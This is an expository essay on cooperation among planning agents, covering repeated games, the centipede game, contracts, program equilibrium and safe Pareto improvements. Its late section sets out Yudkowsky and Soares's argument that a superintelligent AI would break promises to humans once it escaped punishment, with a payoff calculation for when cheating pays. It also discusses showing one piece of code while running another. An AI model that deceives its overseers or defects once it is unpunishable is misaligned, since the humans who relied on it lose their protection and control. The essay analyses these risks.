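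This example does have a win-win outcome. If the leader took a fifth of the good instead of half, the subordinate would earn 0.2 by producing and would produce without inspections. The total would be 1, because no payoff would be lost to inspections, and the leader would get 0.8. But the leader gets 1.5 by coercion. If the leader could set the share as well as the inspections, more foresight would help the leader find the win-win but would give the leader no reason to choose it.

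Perry and Gavrilets compare foresight with several simpler accounts of how people choose, in which players respond to each other with occasional errors, reason a few steps about one another, estimate the other's habits from past rounds, or repeat whatever has worked before. All of these players end up at or close to the outcome where nobody inspects and nobody produces. To avoid that outcome, the leader has to not only model the other player but also see that today's inspection will change tomorrow's behaviour, and care about tomorrow.

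Selective imitation, in which leaders copy other leaders who earn more, also works and needs no foresight. If subordinates always respond to what their own leader did last, a leader who keeps inspecting earns 1.5 a round and one who never inspects earns 0, so inspection spreads. With these payoffs it can spread from any starting level, because punishing a shirker lowers a leader's payoff by 1 and a productive subordinate adds a net 1.5. Some leader still has to try inspecting first, perhaps by accident. Imitation also fails when leaders and subordinates both learn only by imitating and at the same speed. But if subordinates react quickly, a population of leaders who imitate can reach the same outcome as a leader who plans for it.

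### Forecasters among the short-sighted

Perry and Gavrilets assume foresight and don't answer whether it would evolve where nobody had it. In *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments*, Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) study that question for a simpler kind of foresight, in which individuals predict the environment instead of other people.

In their model, each player follows one of two strategies, one of which does more harm to the environment than the other. Which strategy has the higher payoff depends on the state of the environment. Short-sighted players move towards whichever has the higher payoff now, but the environment responds slowly, so they keep overshooting. Fisheries go through similar cycles when boats fish a stock until it collapses, fishing becomes unprofitable, and the stock recovers. The swings lower everyone's average payoff compared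 with a stable environment.

Tilman and colleagues then introduce a few forecasters. A forecaster measures how fast the environment is changing, assumes that rate will continue, and gives less weight to later payoffs. With the discount rate in their main example, this amounts to judging each strategy by the payoff it would have if the present trend continued for about 6.7 units of time. Forecasting reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount, and forecasters compete with short-sighted players only on current payoffs.

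Forecasters can still spread, because they change strategy at better times. As they become more common, they also dampen the swings. But in a steady environment, a forecast adds nothing to what everyone can already see, and making one still lowers a forecaster's payoff, so short-sighted players do better there. The two types end up coexisting, with forecasters making up only about 15% of the population in one example. That minority raises the average payoff of both types to about what a population of only forecasters would earn.

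This is close to a win-win, and selection on present payoffs produces it without any forecaster intending to help the others. But forecasters don't always establish themselves. Whether they do depends on how many there are at first and when in the cycle they appear, and a successful invasion takes many cycles. Their foresight is harmless partly because forecasters in this model cannot use predictions of others' behavior to exploit them.

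### How a known ending undoes cooperation

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma know there will be exactly ten rounds, each defects in the tenth, because there are no later rounds for that choice to affect. Both can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in the ninth round will change the tenth. They therefore defect in the ninth as well, and the same argument then applies to the eighth. Reasoning back from the end of a game is called backward induction. Here it leads both players to defect in every round, and each earns 10 points instead of 30.

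If the game continues after each round with probability 0.9, it also lasts ten rounds on average, but two planners can earn 30 each in equilibrium because they don't know which round will be the last.

The loss is more dramatic in the centipede game. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger part of a growing pile of money or pass. Taking ends the game. In the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey ran with volunteers in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992), the pile starts at 50 cents and doubles with every pass, and whoever takes gets 80% of it.

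| Where the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Player 2 takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Player 1 takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Player 2 takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4, Player 2 gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so a self-interested Player 2 takes. Player 1 foresees this at move 3 and takes $1.60 instead of waiting for $0.80. The same reasoning leads Player 2 to take at move 2 and Player 1 to take at move 1. Player 1 finishes with $0.40 and Player 2 with $0.10, when each would have had sixteen times as much if both had passed at every move.

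Strong natural selection also leads to taking at move 1 in a population of players who simply take at a fixed move, with no planner reasoning its way there. Whoever takes just before the others earns more than they do, so earlier takers replace later ones in many small steps.

### What people do

People seldom play the centipede game this way. According to EconPort, an economics teaching site, the first player ended the game on the first move in only 7% of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games and 1% of their six-move games. When the researchers raised the stakes, the figure was still only 15%. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), a replication, found that cooperation broke down somewhat faster, so the rates depend on how the experimenters set up the game.

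The best evidence on the repeated prisoner's dilemma comes from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017). Students played up to 30 games each, with a new partner every time. Each game had either four or eight rounds, and everyone knew which. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51, and mutual defection paid each 39. If only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the cooperator got 22 in the "easy" version, while in the "difficult" version the defector got 87 and the cooperator got 5.

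Cooperating at the start is worthwhile only if a player thinks the partner is likely enough to cooperate conditionally instead of always defecting. Embrey and colleagues also calculate this minimum probability, and their formula gives the second column here.

| Version | Chance needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
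|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The students seem to have responded to how much cooperation was worth and how much they risked by trying it. One of the games in the middle two rows is twice as long as the other, but both require the same confidence in the partner, and first-round cooperation was about the same. This counts against the explanation that people cooperate more in long games because they cannot reason back through eight rounds.

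With practice, most of them came to cooperate up to some chosen round and defect after it. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, and the best reply to that is to defect from round 5. This is backward induction carried out through experience, and it is slow. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding the first, came about one round earlier with every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation in the early rounds survived after 1,000 games but was still declining. In the other three versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

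A superintelligence could complete the whole chain of reasoning before the first round, but whether it should then defect at once depends on its partner. Against the students in the easy eight-round game, the most profitable plan was at first to cooperate until round 7 or 8, and by the thirtieth game until round 5 or 6. A planner with an accurate model of these people would therefore have cooperated for most of the game. In the difficult eight-round game, the most profitable plan was to defect from the beginning. In theory, cooperation collapses because each player knows that the other will follow the reasoning to its end, and knows that the other knows this. Two superintelligences might come much closer to that mutual knowledge than any two people.

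### Mistakes that help

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) tests whether natural selection could favour reasoners who do not follow the argument to its end. It simulates a population of 500 individuals who play the centipede game. Each individual inherits a belief about when others will take and a number of reasoning steps. With no steps, it takes at the move where it believes others will. With one step, it works out a reply to somebody who does that, with two steps a reply to that reply, and so on. At each step it may make a mistake and arrive at a move that is too early or too late.

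Selection favours individuals who reason, but not those who reason most. In the version of the model that best fits McKelvey and Palfrey's results, the error rate is about 19% and individuals most often use two steps of reasoning, although they could use four without penalty. They also become too optimistic about how long others will wait, and many games last until about halfway.

The error rate makes a large difference. Lenaerts and colleagues set individuals who take at once against optimists, who expect others never to take and reason three steps from there. When the error rate is 6% or less, those who take at once always win. Between 6% and 12%, either type can take over, depending on which is more common at the start, but those who take at once have the advantage. Above 12%, the optimists have the advantage.

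On this evidence, more accurate reasoning could make everyone poorer, but the result depends on assumptions about how individuals think. They all reason in the same way, and each assumes that the other shares its belief and reasons one step less. With two other reasoning procedures, strong selection brought back immediate taking even when individuals made mistakes. Early taking also prevailed when the pile didn't grow. A superintelligence that reasoned flawlessly wouldn't have to assume that its partner reasoned one step less, so the model's low-error cases don't represent one well.

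### Uncertain endings and useful doubts

Few real relationships have a last round that both sides know in advance. For this reason, Fearon thinks the problem matters little in practice, and notes that it can disappear if either player is unsure of the date or unsure that the other is sure. Two superintelligences might expect to deal with each other indefinitely. But a foreseeable event could act as a last round for one of them, such as a planned shutdown or the moment when it becomes strong enough to ignore the other.

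Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that even when the ending is fixed and known, doubt about a player's options, motives or behaviour can sustain cooperation for part of the game. A little doubt may be enough. Suppose there is a chance *q* that your partner in the ten-round game is a machine that always plays grim trigger, and that otherwise it will defect throughout. You could cooperate for nine rounds, as long as your partner does, and defect in the tenth. This earns 32 against the machine and 9 against the defector, while defecting from the start earns 14 and 10 respectively. Cooperating is better if *q* is above 1/19, or about 5%. In a game of 100 rounds, the threshold is 1/199.

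A calculating partner can exploit this doubt by behaving like the machine. If it cooperates, you still think it may be a machine, so you cooperate too. Both of you then earn 3 a round until close to the end, even if neither is a machine. In the centipede game, a player gains by passing if the chance that the other will pass at the next move is more than one in seven. McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a model in which a small percentage of players are altruists, who always pass. Engineering & Science (1994), the magazine of the California Institute of Technology, explains that a selfish player therefore does well to pose as an altruist for a while.

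The evidence that this kind of doubt keeps people cooperating is mixed. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled faster, but the effect was limited. People also weren't simply mistaken about their partners. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other to do. Their answers were generally accurate, and they expected play to go differently in games with a fixed end. Embrey and colleagues find some support for another explanation, that players are content with a strategy close to the best one. In the easy eight-round game, some of the most popular strategies were too cooperative to be the best reply, but they earned nearly as much.

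Both explanations might fail for a superintelligence. An agent that always pursues the last fraction of a point would not settle for a nearly optimal strategy. If two agents could inspect each other's designs and confirm that both were purely calculating, neither could benefit from being mistaken for another kind of agent. They would need another way to cooperate, such as a binding contract.

### Patience and hard bargaining

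A planner's patience helps to enforce an agreement once it exists, but Fearon argues that it can also delay the agreement. Usually, many different treaties would leave both sides better off than no treaty, and the sides disagree about which is best. The treaty may stay in force for decades, so a patient party has more to gain from holding out for better terms.

He models this as a contest in which two states can choose only between two deals. Each prefers a different deal, both lose something every year they go without agreement, and the first to give in gets the deal it likes less. In his example, a state's preferred deal is worth 1 a year to it, the other deal is worth 0, and each state loses 5 a year until they agree. In the least efficient equilibrium, the average delay is 1/(10*r*) years, where *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future.

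| Discount rate per year | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 10 years | 10% |

In this equilibrium each side is always indifferent between giving in and waiting longer. On average, then, neither does better than if it had given in on the first day, because the delay uses up the entire value of the better terms. Very patient parties may hardly notice a ten-year delay, since ten years is a small part of the future they care about, but anyone else who depends on the agreement has to wait just as long.

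A fixed end date can undermine enforcement, because the parties may cheat as the end approaches. But it speeds up bargaining, because they have less time left to enjoy better terms.

Fearon's game also has equilibria in which one side is likely to give in at once, so a long delay isn't inevitable. In standard bargaining models, the parties agree immediately if they can propose any division and each knows what the other stands to lose. Delay can return when those losses are private, because holding out is then a way to prove that you can bear them. Superintelligences that could read each other's positions accurately might avoid much of this wasteful delay, in which case their skill at modelling others would matter more than their patience.

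His main historical case is the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Both governments expected to face each other for a long time and found the race expensive, so the theory of repeated games predicts a deal. They did not reach one partly because monitoring was difficult. The Soviets refused inspections on their territory, and satellites could not replace inspections until the 1960s. But American leaders also thought they could outlast their opponent. In 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return.

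Trade negotiations also fit Fearon's argument. In the round of talks that ended in 1967, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. Governments often reach short-term agreements quickly, such as those to steady a currency, while Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades. Fearon offers these comparisons as preliminary evidence because a government's patience is hard to measure and territorial disputes differ from currency agreements in many other ways.

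## How planners make binding agreements, and what blocks them

Natural selection made mitochondria and their host cells depend on one another without either side planning it. Planners can describe a deal that nobody has tried, work out what each party would gain, and bind themselves to it before anyone acts. Such a commitment, meaning a credible restriction on one's own later choices, can secure cooperation even when both sides know they will never interact again.

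### Side payments

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma sign an enforceable contract: anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3 points.

| Payoff to | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| a defector | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does. Any payment above 2 points has this effect, and if both players cooperate, neither has to pay. The contract removes the gain from cheating without adding anything to the total.

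The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely and enforce the result will choose the most valuable course of action, whoever holds the legal right at the start. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a study of cooperation among AI agents, includes a game that illustrates this. One party can either keep 1 point for itself or do a favour that brings its neighbour 10. Without a deal, it keeps the point. If the neighbour pays 5 for the favour, both end up with 5. If the neighbour instead had a right to the favour from the start, the first party would offer at most 1 point to be let off, and the neighbour would refuse. The favour happens in both cases, and the legal right affects only how the two divide the 10 points.

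Whether a contract produces cooperation also depends on how the parties make it. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, a player could promise 1.1 points to a partner who cooperates while the player defects. The partner would cooperate, because it would get only 1 by defecting, and the player would keep 3.9, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. If both players make this promise, they are back in the hawk-dove game, each holding out for the other to accept the smaller share. One remedy is a contract that takes effect only when everybody has accepted it.

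Even then, somebody has to enforce the contract, and the payment has to be worth something to the recipient. Money usually is, but an heirloom may matter only to its owner. Rejecting every contract and defecting is also an equilibrium, because no player can put a contract into force by accepting it alone.

### Mediators

A mediator acts for the players who delegate their choice to it, following a plan that everyone has seen in advance. It doesn't move points between players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

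If your partner delegates, you earn 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If your partner acts alone, delegating earns you the same as defecting. So delegating never earns you less than defecting, and it earns you more if your partner also delegates.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every party prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a suitable contract or mediator can make that outcome an equilibrium. In their tests with language models, contracts and mediators also produced more cooperation than repeated play or reputation. But somebody has to write the contract or the mediator's plan. That is easy in the prisoner's dilemma because the players' positions are identical. When their positions differ, each party has a reason to propose a mediator that favours it.

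The parties also have to trust the mediator. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest how two superintelligences could do this. The two could supervise the construction of a third and gradually transfer power to it, until it was strong enough to carry out their deal. Small steps limit what either side loses if the other stops halfway.

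### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents might be able to make binding agreements without a third party. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined *program equilibrium* for games in which each player submits a computer program, and the programs read each other's code before choosing a move. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If your partner submits this program, you earn 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. So when both players submit it, neither can gain by switching, even if they play only one round.

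Programs of this kind can also support lopsided deals. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's result that any feasible set of payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the others try to minimise its payoff. Both programs might specify, for example, that player A always cooperates and player B cooperates 60% of the time. A then averages 1.8 and B averages 3.8, and A accepts this because any other program would earn it 1 or less. Like patience in repeated games, reading code makes many deals possible but doesn't determine which one the players reach.

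The matching rule is also brittle. If two programmers write the same rule with different spacing, or in different languages, their programs will defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) likens a population of such programs to a war between cliques.

Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, which makes it look as if both will fail. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports putting the case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom at first got it wrong.

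To see why, let *p* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *p* exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and *p* will be true. This argument relies only on the programs' code, so it is itself a proof that if *p* is provable, *p* is true. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. A proof of *p* therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

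The spacing and programming language of an opponent's code don't affect FairBot's decision, and as long as FairBot's logic is sound, no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. The original argument doesn't account for how long the search for a proof takes. Critch shows that it still holds for programs that only search for proofs up to a maximum length, provided both programs' limits are long enough, even if they differ.

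Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection just as easily. Suppose each program looked for a proof that the other would defect, defected if it found one, and cooperated otherwise. By the same reasoning, both would defect, so someone has to design the agents to look for a proof of cooperation first.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 when it could safely take 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against unconditional cooperators, who earn 0. PrudentBot's ability to reason about other programs lets it reach win-win outcomes with capable programs, but also lets it identify naive ones it can safely exploit.

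Large neural networks are a problem for both programs because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove much about what a network will do. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) replaces proof with simulation. His program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program to see how that program would act against it, and copies that action.

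Without the small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If it is 5%, they go through an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates outright, and the rest then copy that choice one after another. A program that always defects earns 5 when its opponent cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, while a cooperator earns 3. The strategy is tit-for-tat, except that the earlier rounds are only simulated.

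Simulators and provers can cooperate with each other, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) and explains in episode *49* (2026) of the AI safety podcast AXRP. In the simplest case, the prover only has to prove that if it cooperates, the simulator will too. This follows immediately because the simulator simulates the prover and copies its action.

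With three players, each program has two others to simulate. If it has a 5% chance of stopping, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. They also prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based program can reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's result allows.

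### Cooperation between copies

Two copies of the same deterministic program, given the same input, will do the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma they can only get 3 each or 1 each, so a copy that knows its partner is a copy has a reason to cooperate. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended the argument to any group of people who know that they are all equally rational, and called it *superrationality*. He argued that if logic leads one of them to cooperate, it leads them all to.

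Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, turn the idea into a formula. Each player chooses a probability *p* of cooperating, on the assumption that the other player, being in the same position, will choose the same *p*. With *T*, *R* and *P* as before and 0 for a cooperator whose partner defects, each player expects

*W* = *p*²(*R* + *P* − *T*) + *p*(*T* − 2*P*) + *P*

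Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate with the same probability *p*. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets 0. When *T*, *R* and *P* are 5, 3 and 1, the average payoff is highest at *p* = 1, so both always cooperate. When *T* exceeds 2*R*, the best choice is *p* = (*T* − 2*P*)/(2(*T* − *R* − *P*)). If *T* rises to 10, for example, each player should cooperate two-thirds of the time and will average 3.67. Always cooperating would bring each player only 3, because the two players get 10 points in total when one defects and 6 when both cooperate. Sasidevan and Sinha contrast this result with Hofstadter's argument, which they read as recommending cooperation every time.

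The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that such arguments exclude any outcome in which the players act differently, and so treat two decisions as one. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that all four outcomes remain possible in their version because each player randomises separately. This only partly meets the objection, since their players still assume that a change in their own probability comes with an equal change in the other player's.

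That assumption is true of exact copies, and true to some degree of agents that are merely alike. Suppose your partner makes the same choice as you with probability *s*. Your expected payoff is then 3*s* if you cooperate and 5 − 4*s* if you defect, so cooperating looks better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71%. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), which studies agents of this kind, notes that the philosophical literature had only informally discussed agents that aren't exact copies. Philosophers also disagree about whether the calculation is legitimate. Those who think a choice should be judged only by what it causes would defect even against a perfect copy, because their choice doesn't cause the copy's.

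Many copies of one AI model already work for different users, so cooperation between copies may be common among AI systems. Such cooperation is less likely between two superintelligences that different developers built in different ways.

### Lowering the price of disagreement

Parties that can commit to anything may still fail to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain this with Chicken, another name for the hawk-dove game. Each player can dare or swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 3 each, and if both dare they lose 9 each. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each an average of 3. But if each believes the other will swerve, each refuses the coin because they expect to get 5 by daring, and then both dare and lose 9.

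They could still accept an agreement that improves the result whichever of them is right. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets a commission decide whether to send an army to claim the desert or keep the army at home and yield. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

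| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also disarm and send only their leaders to make or drop the claim. Disarming alone would be foolish, because the armed neighbour would invade. But if both disarm and both leaders claim the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1.

So each parliament gives its commission two instructions, on condition that the other parliament does the same. The commission must send only the leader, and it must treat a clash of claims as a loss of 3, as though it were war. The commissions now face the same choices with the same scores as before, so they should make the same demands. If Aliceland would have got the desert, it still does. If there would have been a war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. If each commission demands the desert a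 quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium of the original game, each country's average rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know that figure, or agree on any other, to see that the instructions can't make either country worse off.

The method depends on the second instruction, because a commission that cared about the real result would notice that a clash had become harmless and claim the desert every time. Two superintelligences using this method would have to bind themselves, or the agents they send, to treat a harmless outcome as a disaster.

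Sauerberg and Oesterheld add payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, the second player has an extra move that gives the first player 8 and itself nothing. It would never normally make this move, but it can agree to do so in return for some of the 8. The players first write down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement turns each combination into real moves and payments. A player who would have had 1 now gets 3, and two who would both have swerved get 4 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which preserves the strategic balance. To do this, the agreement must keep some risk of a collision. If both players write "dare", they run a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the real collision, and each loses 2 points on average instead of 9.

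In randomly generated games, payments made such improvements substantially more common. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to agents that read each other's code. Its programs work out the result of their ordinary demands and renegotiate only if that result would be wasteful. But there may be several ways to improve on a clash, and the parties can disagree about which to use. These methods also don't make anyone's demands more modest. A party that has already locked in an incompatible demand, perhaps in a race to commit first, may be unable to join.

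### When each side knows only its own value

Bargaining also fails when each side knows what a deal is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an object at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. They each write down a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

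The buyer has a reason to understate what the object is worth to it, and the seller has a reason to overstate. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer bids two-thirds of its valuation plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two-thirds of its valuation plus $25. A buyer who values the object at $70 therefore bids $55, and a seller who values it at $50 asks for $58.33. They don't trade, although any price between $50 and $70 would have benefited both. With these strategies, trade happens only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does, which is a quarter of the range of possible valuations.

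The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other procedure would bring these two a larger gain on average. Even so, 44% of the beneficial trades fail. Those trades have the least to gain, so the parties still get 84% of the possible benefit. More generally, if the parties' possible values overlap, no procedure can guarantee every beneficial trade unless somebody forces them to take part or adds money from outside.

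Greater intelligence doesn't get around the theorem, which already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. An outside subsidy could restore every worthwhile trade, but in this example it would have to average $16.67 per pair, which is as much as the average gain from trade. A better solution is for both sides to prove their valuations. If the seller could prove that it values the object at $50, and the buyer that it values it at $70, neither could gain by misstating its value. A buyer with a high value would prefer not to disclose it, but if buyers with low values were proving theirs to get a lower price, silence would reveal that its value was high. Superintelligences that could open their valuations to inspection might therefore avoid most of the loss. Even without inspection, they could get 84% of the possible gain, far more than blind selection could be expected to produce from a trade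 that no organism had ever tried.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

This kind of disclosure, like program equilibrium, works only if an agent runs the code it shows. An agent that displayed FairBot's code but ran a program that always defects would earn 5 points against a trusting partner. If partners expect this trick, they ignore the code they see, and everyone earns 1 point again. An agent may also show the code it is running and replace it later.

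Human institutions offer a partial precedent. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld compares a country's constitution and laws to source code that other governments can read, and adds that they can also study the people who carry out those laws. But he notes that trading firms keep their programs secret, because their business is nearly zero-sum and a rival could use the code against them. Agents will probably open themselves to inspection only where they expect to gain more from cooperation than they risk by being predictable.

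*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that the other side can verify without reading any code, by checking afterwards what happened in the game. For example, if a player promises never to use a particular move, using it exposes the breach. Checking afterwards deters cheating only if the injured party can still respond, so this method suits parties of roughly equal strength.

### Would an AI keep a promise to humans?

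Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligences could use such methods with one another but that humans could not rely on them. They consider an AI that humans can still shut down but that might grow into a superintelligence. The humans let it grow, and in return it promises to devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future they would like. Both sides would gain if it kept its word. Yudkowsky and Soares give two reasons to think it wouldn't.

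The first obstacle concerns motives. People sometimes keep promises even when nobody would punish them for cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the crudeness of natural selection. The benefits of a good reputation come in the distant future, so selection had trouble producing people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. A general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same instinct, and think any version it did acquire would become unrecognisable as the AI grew more capable. If they are right, people are honest partly because natural selection is blind, and an agent with perfect foresight would lack this benefit.

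The second part is about incentives, because nobody can punish the AI for breaking the deal once it is far stronger than humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with European powers that broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist. For the stronger side, this was like the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when the other player can no longer punish defection.

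An AI that foresaw this problem might want to bind itself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that it might succeed, but say that humans could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare humanity to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, and a broken one is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. If fewer do, even honest dealers can't sell. A superintelligence could examine another superintelligence to check whether its commitment was real, but humans could not, and any tools the AI offered to help them check might be part of the deception.

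A superintelligence might keep its promises to humans because it would need a good reputation with others, such as rival AI systems or civilisations it had yet to meet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it might keep its promises to anyone able to detect a cheat and break those it made to the gullible. Later partners who could read its code would see that it was safe for them to deal with, so its betrayal of humans might not put them off. Reputation protects humans better if those partners can't read the AI's code and have to judge it by its record.

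Repeated dealings offer more protection, but only while the AI still needs something from people. If it may soon be too strong to punish, future rounds count for less, just as they would if it were impatient. Suppose the chance of another round is 0.9, and there is a 10% chance before each round that the AI will permanently escape punishment. Its effective continuation probability is then 0.81, well above the minimum of 0.5 needed for cooperation, so it does better by keeping its word for now. Once the chance of escape passes 44%, it does better by cheating. It therefore makes sense to arrange deals in small instalments, with each side delivering as it goes. In the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, by contrast, humans give up their power first and the AI delivers its side afterwards.

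The AI could also deliver first, for example by doing useful work now for a later reward. The AI would then have to trust people to keep their word, instead of people having to trust the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that in 2024 some users got more thorough answers from ChatGPT by promising it $2,000 that they did not intend to pay. Both writers think people should not make false promises like this, whether or not the system is conscious.

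The most complete answer is a design that people can verify. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would work in principle. If humans could see what a young AI would become, and released only those that would keep their promises, then an AI that wanted to be released would have a reason to be the kind that keeps them. The test would have to be very accurate. For comparison, if one used car in ten works and a mechanic approves every working car, the buyer can pay $8,000 only if the mechanic wrongly approves fewer than one broken car in 36. A test of an AI would also have to predict how a much more capable successor would behave, which is harder than checking whether the present system is sincere.

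The part of the argument about motives is less secure than the part about verification because it depends on a forecast about what training will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect that weaker AI systems may keep their deals. The point about verification would hold even if that forecast were wrong and most superintelligences would keep a promise, because people who could not identify the exceptions would still be risking everything on the one they released.

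## How prediction lets one party exploit or deceive another

People who cannot check an AI's promises are at risk because the AI understands them better than they understand it. A similar imbalance can arise between any two parties when one plans and the other only adapts. Press and Dyson's 2012 paper, *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, is the closest formal match to the dispute between foresight and blind selection. One player has a theory of mind, meaning that it recognises that the other has a strategy that might change. The other player, which Press and Dyson call "evolutionary", shifts its behaviour in whatever direction raises its own score, without considering what its partner is doing.

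### How extortion works

The two play the prisoner's dilemma over and over with the usual payoffs, and each cares about its average score. Both can secure 1 point a round by defecting, so anything above 1 is a surplus. The planner wants its own surplus to be three times its partner's. It can enforce this by looking only at the last round and cooperating with these probabilities:

| Last round | Planner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Chance that the planner cooperates next |
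|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 |
| only the planner cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 |
| both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every value in the last column comes from the same formula. After each round, the planner's chance of cooperating changes by its own surplus minus three times its partner's, all divided by 26. If both cooperated, the change is (2 − 6)/26, so the chance drops from 1 to 11/13. If only the partner cooperated, the change is (4 + 3)/26, so the chance rises from 0 to 7/26.

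A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so its rises and falls must cancel out over a long game. Whatever the partner does, they cancel only if the planner's surplus averages exactly three times the partner's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines. Press and Dyson call such strategies *zero-determinant* because their own proof makes the determinant of a matrix equal zero.

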